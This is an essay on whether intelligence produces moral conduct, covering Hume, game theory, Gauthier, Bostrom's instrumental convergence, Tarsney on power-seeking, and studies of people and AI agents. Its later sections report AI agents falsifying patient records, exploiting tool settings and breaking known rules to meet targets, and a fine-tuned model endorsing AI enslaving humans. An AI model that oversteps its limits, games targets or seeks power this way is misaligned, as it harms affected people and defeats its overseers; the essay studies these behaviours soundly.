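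Hume admits it would be hard to convince a man who thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer. He says honest people feel too much disgust at treachery to be tempted by profit, and that they value a clear conscience. He adds that knaves often ruin themselves, because they plan to cheat in moderation and then meet a temptation they can't resist. In his view, even a successful knave has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

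Hume's appeal to conscience works only for people who already care about being honest, since a knave who feels no guilt loses nothing by cheating. Hume's warning about temptation gives the knave a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on conscience, but that reason becomes weaker as the knave's judgement improves. A knave who always knew which thefts were safe would have no reason to follow Hume's advice.

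Hume also imagines a man who can choose his own desires, and thinks he would do well to choose benevolence, because it is pleasant to feel and makes other people wish him success. This would be an instrumental reason to acquire a terminal goal. It would persuade only an agent that wants to be happy, and Hume notes that people who lack kind feelings can't produce them just by seeing their advantages.

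### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theory makes it possible to say more exactly when honesty pays. Imagine two traders who exchange sealed crates. Each can send good wares, which counts as cooperating, or rubbish, which counts as cheating. The payoffs to the first trader are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| First trader cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| First trader cheats | 5 | 1 |

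The partner's payoffs follow the same pattern. If they trade only once, each trader does better by cheating whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two traders who care only about their own payoffs therefore get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a version of the game with prison sentences as payoffs.

If they trade repeatedly, each can reward or punish what the other did earlier, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another, and that the partner cooperates until someone cheats him and then cheats for ever. The first trader can expect

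cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3 / (1 − δ)

cheating: 5 + δ + δ² + ... = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

Cheating gains him 2 now and loses him 2 in every later round, so honesty is worthwhile if he can expect at least one more round on average.

| Chance of another round | Cooperating | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
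| 20% | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 30 | 14 |

The traders need no goodwill for this, and it doesn't matter what they want the proceeds for. But the calculation assumes a partner who starts by cooperating. If each expects the other to cheat in every round, neither gains by being honest, however likely another round is. Intelligence alone therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, even when it would leave both better off.

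### What removes the incentive

If both traders know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it. Good behaviour in the round before then can't earn a reward, so they cheat in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This requires each trader to be confident that the other will reason the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. If the players had known the number of rounds and reasoned this way, they would have cheated every time.

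**No detection.** A partner who opens a crate of spoiled goods may blame the damp. Suppose he realizes that he has been cheated with probability q each time, and otherwise continues to cooperate. Honesty then pays only if

q ≥ (1 − δ) / δ.

With a 90% chance of another round, the other trader has to catch about one cheat in nine for honesty to do at least as well as cheating. If he catches only one in twenty, a trader who cheats every time can expect about 37.6, compared with 30 for honesty. When the chance of another round is 50%, he has to catch every cheat. The ring of Gyges reduces q, the chance of catching a cheat, to zero, so its wearer always does better by cheating.

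**Cheating can be the better choice when the partner is too weak to retaliate.** Retaliation in the original game brings the cheat's payoff down to 1. If a weaker partner can bring it down only to 2.5, the chance of another round has to be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 2.5), or 80%, for cooperation to do as well as cheating. If the partner can't bring it below 3, cheating is the better choice however long the relationship lasts. Animals and small children are too weak to retaliate against most adults, and so are people who haven't been born yet. Hobbes's Foole hopes that taking the throne will leave everyone else too weak to retaliate against him.

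### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Retaliation can't explain why anyone would keep an agreement in the last round. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to answer the Foole by asking what sort of person it is rational to be. A *straightforward maximizer* always does what is best for himself. A *constrained maximizer* is disposed to pass up some advantages to keep fair arrangements with others disposed to do the same. Gauthier argues that constrained maximizers can expect to do better if there are enough of them and they are reasonably good at telling the two types apart.

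The payoffs from the crates, used for a single exchange between strangers, show how this works. Suppose half the population is constrained. Two constrained people recognize each other and cooperate 80% of the time, and otherwise both cheat. A straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one 10% of the time. The average payoffs are

constrained: 0.5 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.75

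straightforward: 0.5 × (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2.

If straightforward maximizers fool constrained ones 40% of the time, they do better, averaging 1.8 against 1.6. The two groups do equally well when the rate is 32%. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, that break-even rate falls to about 12%, because constrained maximizers then meet so few others to cooperate with.

Adeimantus's clever young man would object that other people respond only to what he seems to be. He does best if he seems to be a constrained maximizer but is a straightforward one, and a good enough liar can manage this. Gauthier's argument depends on such liars being rare. Greater intelligence could make them more common or easier to catch, depending on whether it improves lying or lie detection more. But an agent far more intelligent than everyone it deals with could probably fool them most of the time.

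Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, works out limits on how well people must be able to read one another. The paper also raises the difficulty that Gauthier's argument can seem to apply only to one rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The figures above have the same difficulty because they fix the share of honest people in advance. If everyone is choosing what sort of person to be, nobody can take that share for granted.

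Gauthier also has to show that it is rational to act on the disposition, not just to acquire it. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, he argues that it is rational to acquire the disposition because of what it brings, and that once you have it, it is rational to act on it. The second step doesn't follow from the first. A government might prevent a nuclear attack by becoming disposed to retaliate, but if the attack comes anyway, retaliation may do nobody any good. Similarly, once your partner has sent his crate, your honest disposition has already brought you its benefit. You may well send yours, because that is the sort of person you have become, but Gauthier needs to show that you would be *irrational* not to.

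An agent could avoid both difficulties by adopting promise-keeping as a terminal goal, as Bostrom suggests, and letting potential partners check that it had done so. Appearing trustworthy would then no longer be enough, and the agent would have a reason to keep its word after its partner had done its part. Partners would also need to know that the agent couldn't change its goals back afterwards. The new goal would have some moral content, but it would cover only the agent's agreements, so the agent would still have no reason to be fair to anyone it didn't need to bargain with.

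### Instrumental convergence

The same reasoning that leads a trader to be honest can lead an agent to use harmful means. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The director of a charity, a Mafioso and Ana want very different things, but more money would help all three, and each needs to stay alive to achieve much.

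An agent may pursue these goals well beyond a modest level. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to keep checking that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by using resources and has nothing better to do, it has a reason to continue.

An agent could use resources that other agents hold, and those agents may also be threats. A paperclip maximizer that pays for its steel while it depends on its suppliers would have reason to seize the steel if it became strong enough. Bostrom recognizes that competition complicates this, because an agent that arrives late may find everything taken, and one that suspects it has powerful rivals has to consider how they will react.

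### When power-seeking follows

Later writers often group these goals together as forms of power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports an objection by Gallow, who accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. Power is bound to be useful if we define it as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, but then the claim that it is useful is uninteresting. In practice, having power usually means giving something up. For example, Ana might have more influence as mayor, but she would have fewer evenings with her father.

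Tarsney tries to find a version of the idea that is true but not trivial. He considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose final goals we know nothing about. To represent our ignorance, he supposes that its utilities are random and that it is equally likely to favour any outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

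Suppose an agent with random goals can take a path that lets it choose between outcomes A and B, or a path that leads only to A. If it prefers B, it takes the first path. If it prefers A, the paths are equally good, and it tosses a coin. Leaving aside exact ties between A and B, it takes the first path 75% of the time. Tarsney proves that such an agent is always more likely to take a path that keeps every option of the other and adds some. If a path improves the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it, and would accept at least a small risk to do so. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can usually do nothing, as it would if it were dead, and has other options too.

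Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict which option an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. In his example, there are four possible outcomes, and the agent chooses between two powers. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

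| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three outcomes (utilities 1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes one outcome (utilities 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't predict which of these an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

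The prediction is firmer for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind can do better than having it, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But an agent might still not try to get it, because it could fail and end up worse off. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the agent's current life is worth 0.9, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90%, but if its life is worth 0.2, a chance above 20% is enough. Tarsney concludes that convergence may be of little use for predicting how agents behave in a world like ours, where nobody can expect absolute power, but more useful for agents with a good chance of getting it.

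Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends will all agree to whatever pizza anyone suggests, each of them has absolute power over the order. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't give way. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, and he allows that their goals might make them disinclined to seek power.

### Whom this kind of morality protects

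Honesty is useful to a selfish agent mostly in the conditions where Tarsney finds power-seeking hard to predict. When many agents have similar strength and expect to meet again, a selfish agent has reason to keep its agreements, and trying to dominate the others is risky. An agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power has less to fear from retaliation and more to gain from taking what it wants.

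Self-interest can produce a good deal of decent behaviour among equals who can observe one another. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even an inexperienced child, because a reputation for fairness is good for trade. The child pays a fair price, but the shopkeeper's reason has nothing to do with the child. He would lose that reason if the child were a stranger passing through on the day before the shop closed for good.

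Other people can sometimes protect those who can't retaliate. If the shopkeeper's regular customers would leave on hearing that he had cheated a child, he has a reason to be fair to children too. They might leave because they feared he would cheat them next, but if he cheats only children, adults have little to fear. The child's protection then depends on customers who care about children for the children's own sake.

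An agent's good record is also weak evidence of how it will behave once it becomes much stronger. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi, and which cooperates with people because this gets it more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once, even though its final goal had not changed.

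## What has been observed about intelligence and moral conduct

Swedish men who do well on an intelligence test have fewer convictions for violence, and groups of high-scoring students cooperate more in some repeated games. Neither fact shows that intelligence gives people moral goals, since a selfish person often has reason to keep agreements and stay out of prison. The evidence about AI systems is more mixed. Some newer or larger models break rules more often than older or smaller ones, and others less often.

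These studies also differ in whether they measure moral knowledge, moral judgement or moral conduct. Ana may know that the law forbids taking money from the till, judge that it would be wrong to take it tonight, and take it anyway. Someone's moral knowledge or judgement is therefore only weak evidence of their conduct.

One brilliant murderer proves that intelligence and wickedness *can* go together. Researchers who want to show that intelligent people *tend* to behave better have to compare many people, chosen without regard to their conduct. They also have to compare people who are alike in other respects if they want to show that intelligence is the cause, which is much harder.

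### Great scientists and the Nazis

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Dung, who cites him, adds that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. He names Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception.

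Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in physics, are clearer exceptions. They campaigned for Hitler and against what they called "Jewish physics".

The wider pattern is hard to interpret. Many of the scientists who left were Jewish or had Jewish families, and in 1933 the government began dismissing them from their posts, so they needed no unusual moral insight to oppose it. Scientists also had foreign colleagues who could find them work, so they could leave more easily than a baker who hated Hitler just as much. People who choose examples from memory will think of Einstein before they think of the hundreds of professors who signed a vow of allegiance to Hitler. A fair test would compare how often more and less intelligent Germans opposed the regime, among those with similar backgrounds, politics and chances of emigrating.

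### Cognitive ability and violent crime

National registers avoid the problem of choosing examples. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, linked the cognitive test scores of 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 to court records up to 2009. The army had tested the men at about 18, on a scale from 1 to 9 with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Among the pairs of brothers in the study, men with at least one violent conviction averaged 3.8, compared with 5.2 for men with none.

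A troubled home might both lower a boy's score and make him violent. Frisell and colleagues first adjusted for family income, growing up with a single mother and the size of the town, which made almost no difference. They then compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing. Their regression coefficient, which measures how fast the risk of a conviction falls as the score rises, changed as follows:

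| Comparison | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| All men | −0.19 |
| Half-brothers who grew up apart | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers who grew up together | −0.13 |
| Full brothers | −0.10 |

Suppose a man with an average score has a 5.5% chance of a violent conviction. A man who scores two points higher would then have a chance of about 2.4% if the coefficient is −0.19, or about 3.6% if it is −0.10.

Errors in the test explain some of the decrease, because they distort comparisons between brothers more than comparisons between strangers. But Frisell and colleagues calculated that these errors alone would have left the coefficient for full brothers between −0.14 and −0.17. They concluded that factors that brothers share account for part of the association, but that childhood environment doesn't account for most of it. They couldn't rule out other traits, such as impulsiveness, that differ between brothers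 about as much as intelligence does.

Convictions also depend on who gets caught, and Frisell and colleagues think less intelligent offenders are probably easier to identify and do worse under questioning. If a man who scores two points above average were as violent as the average man, courts would have to convict him less than half as often to produce the gap between 2.4% and 5.5%. That difference seems too large to explain only by his being better at avoiding conviction. In the comparison between full brothers, courts would have to convict him about two-thirds as often, which is easier to believe.

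Even if more intelligent men are less violent, their motives may be no better. A man who hits a stranger in a bar gains very little and may go to prison, so Hume's sensible knave would leave the stranger alone. Fraud might give a different result, since a clever person has more to gain from it, but the study covered only violent crime, excluding sexual offences. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies suggesting that among people with psychopathic personalities, the more intelligent may be *more* violent.

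### Intelligence and cooperation in repeated games

In the laboratory, researchers can observe conduct directly instead of relying on the courts. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) found that intelligence had a large positive effect on cooperation in the long run. They recruited 792 students from the University of Warwick. In the main sessions, they grouped the students by intelligence test score, without telling them, and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

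Two students who cooperated earned 48 units each, and two who cheated earned 25 each. If only one cheated, he earned 50 and his partner earned 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another, so a student could expect three more on average. If he cheated a partner who then cheated in every later round, he gained 2 units at once and lost 23 in each of those rounds. Even a student who cared only about money therefore did better, on average, by cooperating with such a partner.

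The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. The rate then rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring group but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring group. Proto and colleagues traced much of the gap to students in the low-scoring group who cheated just after both partners had cooperated. They compare this to *goal neglect*, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. They found no such difference between the groups in two other games, where players had nothing to gain in the short term by departing from a successful pattern.

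The two groups of students seem to have had similar motives. When Proto and colleagues asked them afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, both groups gave much the same answers. When the chance of another round was only 50%, both cooperated at similarly low rates, apart from one high-scoring session. They could still have earned more by cooperating, because these payoffs only require a chance of about 8%, but each student had to trust the other to cooperate too. Proto and colleagues conclude that more intelligent people do not cooperate unconditionally.

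This is better evidence about cause than a list of famous scientists, because the groups were otherwise fairly similar and played under the same rules. But nobody can assign intelligence to students at random, and these students all attended one university. The experiment also concerns moral conduct that benefits the person who engages in it. Students with high scores learned to be prudent, in that they stopped giving up 23 units a round to gain 2.

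When people with high and low scores on intelligence tests played together without knowing one another's scores, the higher scorers did not use their ability to exploit others. They cooperated more often, and the two groups' earnings converged. In a later experiment, reported in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about one another's intelligence, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. Higher scorers trusted their partners less when those partners had lower ability. In another game, in which players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best.

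### Whether ethics professors behave better

Professors of ethics have thought more about right and wrong than professors of chemistry have, but there is no obvious reason to think the ethicists are more intelligent. Comparing how the two groups behave tests whether moral reflection and knowledge improve conduct. The argument that intelligence leads to moral behaviour also assumes that they do.

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about topics including voting, eating meat, giving blood and keeping in touch with one's mother. About 58% of the professors they contacted replied.

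The ethicists held stricter views on some questions. For example, 89% of them thought it morally good to give a tenth of one's income to charity, compared with 73% of the professors outside philosophy. But the ethicists reported giving about the same share of their income as those professors, 3.7% compared with 3.6%. Schwitzgebel and Rust also promised half the professors a $10 donation to a charity if they returned the survey. Ethicists returned it at the same rate, 59%, with or without this offer.

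On a score that gave one point for each of seven kinds of good behaviour, ethicists averaged 4.4, other philosophers 4.3 and everyone else 4.5. In groups of this size, a half-point advantage for the ethicists would probably have been detectable.

Most of these figures rely on what professors said about themselves, which can be inaccurate. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent them emails that appeared to come from students, and found that how often professors claimed to answer such emails was almost unrelated to how often they answered these. Some said afterwards that they had taken "student" to mean a student they knew. The ethicists' answers looked no more or less suspicious than the other philosophers', so exaggeration probably isn't hiding a large difference between the two groups.

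*The Behavior of Ethicists*, a review by the same two philosophers, reports that across their studies ethicists' behavior was on average indistinguishable from other professors'. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes a repeat of the survey with 417 German-speaking professors, which again found that ethicists did not behave better overall.

These results don't show that moral reflection never changes anyone. People who were unusually tempted to behave badly might take up ethics and improve to average through reflection, although this seems unlikely. Answering emails may also be a poor test of moral theory's influence. Still, the results weaken the case for expecting a superintelligent agent to behave well *because* it will know more ethics. The ethicists' stricter opinion about charity did not make them give more, even though they had ordinary human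 feelings to help them act on it.

### What people expect of intelligent machines, and what machines judge right

People tend to assume that a more intelligent machine will be a more moral one. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, reports nine studies of this assumption, with 3,895 participants in total. In two of them, participants rated an AI system, read about a breakthrough that rapidly increased its intelligence, and rated it again. They rated it as more moral after the breakthrough, but also more dangerous. Across the studies, participants credited intelligent machines with moral motivation as well as moral competence.

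This evidence concerns people's expectations, which AI systems may not meet. For the systems now in use, though, those expectations have some basis. Myers and Everett cite research in which more capable models agreed more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this mainly to developers' safety training, and note that a capable model without such training doesn't show the same agreement. If they are right, people who infer good judgement from high ability will often be correct today, but will be mistaken about capable models whose developers skipped the training.

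A model's answers also depend heavily on its instructions. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) tested a model on which actions were acceptable in decisions faced by robots and computers in science fiction. Its answers agreed with human votes 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% of the time when it was given a written list of ethical rules. Under a hostile prompt, agreement was 23.3% without the rules and 92.3% with them. These figures come from a small set of 51 questions with human labels, but they show large changes in judgement with no change in the underlying model. A single score for moral judgement therefore can't be a simple measure of a model's intelligence.

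### AI agents that have to meet a target

A model that makes good moral judgments in a questionnaire may act differently when it has a job to finish. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave models jobs in which an honest effort would miss a target. In one, the model must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have laboratory results just above the limit, and the model can edit their records. Without any evidence, one model decided that these results were probably typing errors and replaced them with lower ones.

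Li and colleagues wrote 40 such scenarios in two versions, one requiring the model to meet the target and the other only encouraging it to. A revised version of their paper reports results for twelve models, mostly from 2026. Four AI models judged the runs. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for xAI's Grok 4.20. The zero comes from 80 runs, and Li and colleagues calculate that Claude's true failure rate could still be almost 9% of scenarios.

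To find out whether stronger models behave better, they compared models within the same family:

| Family | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | 28.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.6, 27B and Max-Preview | 43.8% | 28.8% |
| Grok, 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT, 5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus, 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini Pro, 3.0 and 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

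The newer model violated constraints more often than the older one in four of nine model families and less often in five. Only the increases for Grok and GPT were statistically significant. In three of the families that improved, the violations became clearly less severe. On this evidence, stronger models have no general tendency to behave better or worse. Developers also change much else between versions, so even a clear trend wouldn't show that greater ability caused it.

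Comparing larger and smaller models within a family comes closer to isolating the effect of ability. The larger model behaved better in one family and worse in the other. The larger gpt-oss model sometimes behaved worse because it was more capable. It read the source code of its tools and found settings it could exploit, while the smaller model ran the tools as they were and accepted the result.

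Greater ability can raise the rate of harm without any change in motives. Suppose two models each attempt an unrequested harmful action in 40% of runs. If the stronger model succeeds in 75% of its attempts and the weaker one in 15%, the stronger completes the action in 30% of runs and the weaker in 6%. A test that counted only completed actions would make the stronger model look five times as inclined to do harm, although both tried equally often.

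A weak model can also look better behaved than it is. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that the smaller gpt-oss model often failed to use its work tools at all. It kept some rules only because it never got far enough to break them.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Ignorance doesn't explain most of these violations. Li and colleagues showed models the records of their own runs and asked them to judge what they had done. The models called their conduct unethical in 247 of the 298 runs with violations, or about 83%. Grok 4.20 did so in 46 of 49. The models made these judgements afterwards and were given written criteria, so they may not have judged their actions wrong at the time.

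Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They placed twelve models in simulated workplaces and gave them 97 kinds of task that nobody could complete without breaking a rule. For example, a payment needed two signatures but had only one. The only proper course was to do part of the job, stop and report. A computer program checked whether the model had touched what it was supposed to leave alone, so the main result doesn't depend on grading by another model.

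When the rule appeared only in an internal document, models broke it in 32.2% of runs. The rate rose to 43.6% when Lee and colleagues told them to finish the task and sent them back to work each time they stopped early. In 98.3% of the violations under this pressure, the model had received the text of the rule before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, it had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Its usual reason for going ahead was that the user wanted the task done.

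Because each model did the same tasks with and without the pressure, Lee and colleagues could show that the pressure itself caused more violations. When they put the same rule in the user's instructions instead of a document, models that were not under pressure broke it in only 4.7% of runs. Li and colleagues also found that the setting had a large effect. In two scenarios that called for nearly the same work, models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs for a journal submission but only 4.5% for a grant renewal.

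All these differences appeared without any change in the models' intelligence. Models differed from one another even more, with rates ranging from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for the larger gpt-oss under the same pressure. Neither benchmark estimates how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because both deliberately put a rule and a target in conflict.

Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat ethical and legal requirements as side constraints (limits on which strategies the agents may consider) rather than as factors to weigh against success.

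### How training changes conduct

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same training had almost no such effect.

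The training therefore caused the change, and the apparent deceit in the examples mattered more than the faulty code. Most of the evidence is what the model said, though writing unsafe code for an unsuspecting user is also conduct. Bostrom's thesis suggests that conduct can get worse without a loss of intelligence, and 6,000 pieces of bad code are unlikely to have made the model much worse at reasoning about right and wrong. But the result also counts against the idea that each goal is separate from the others, because training in one kind of deceit made the model behave worse in areas the training had never touched.
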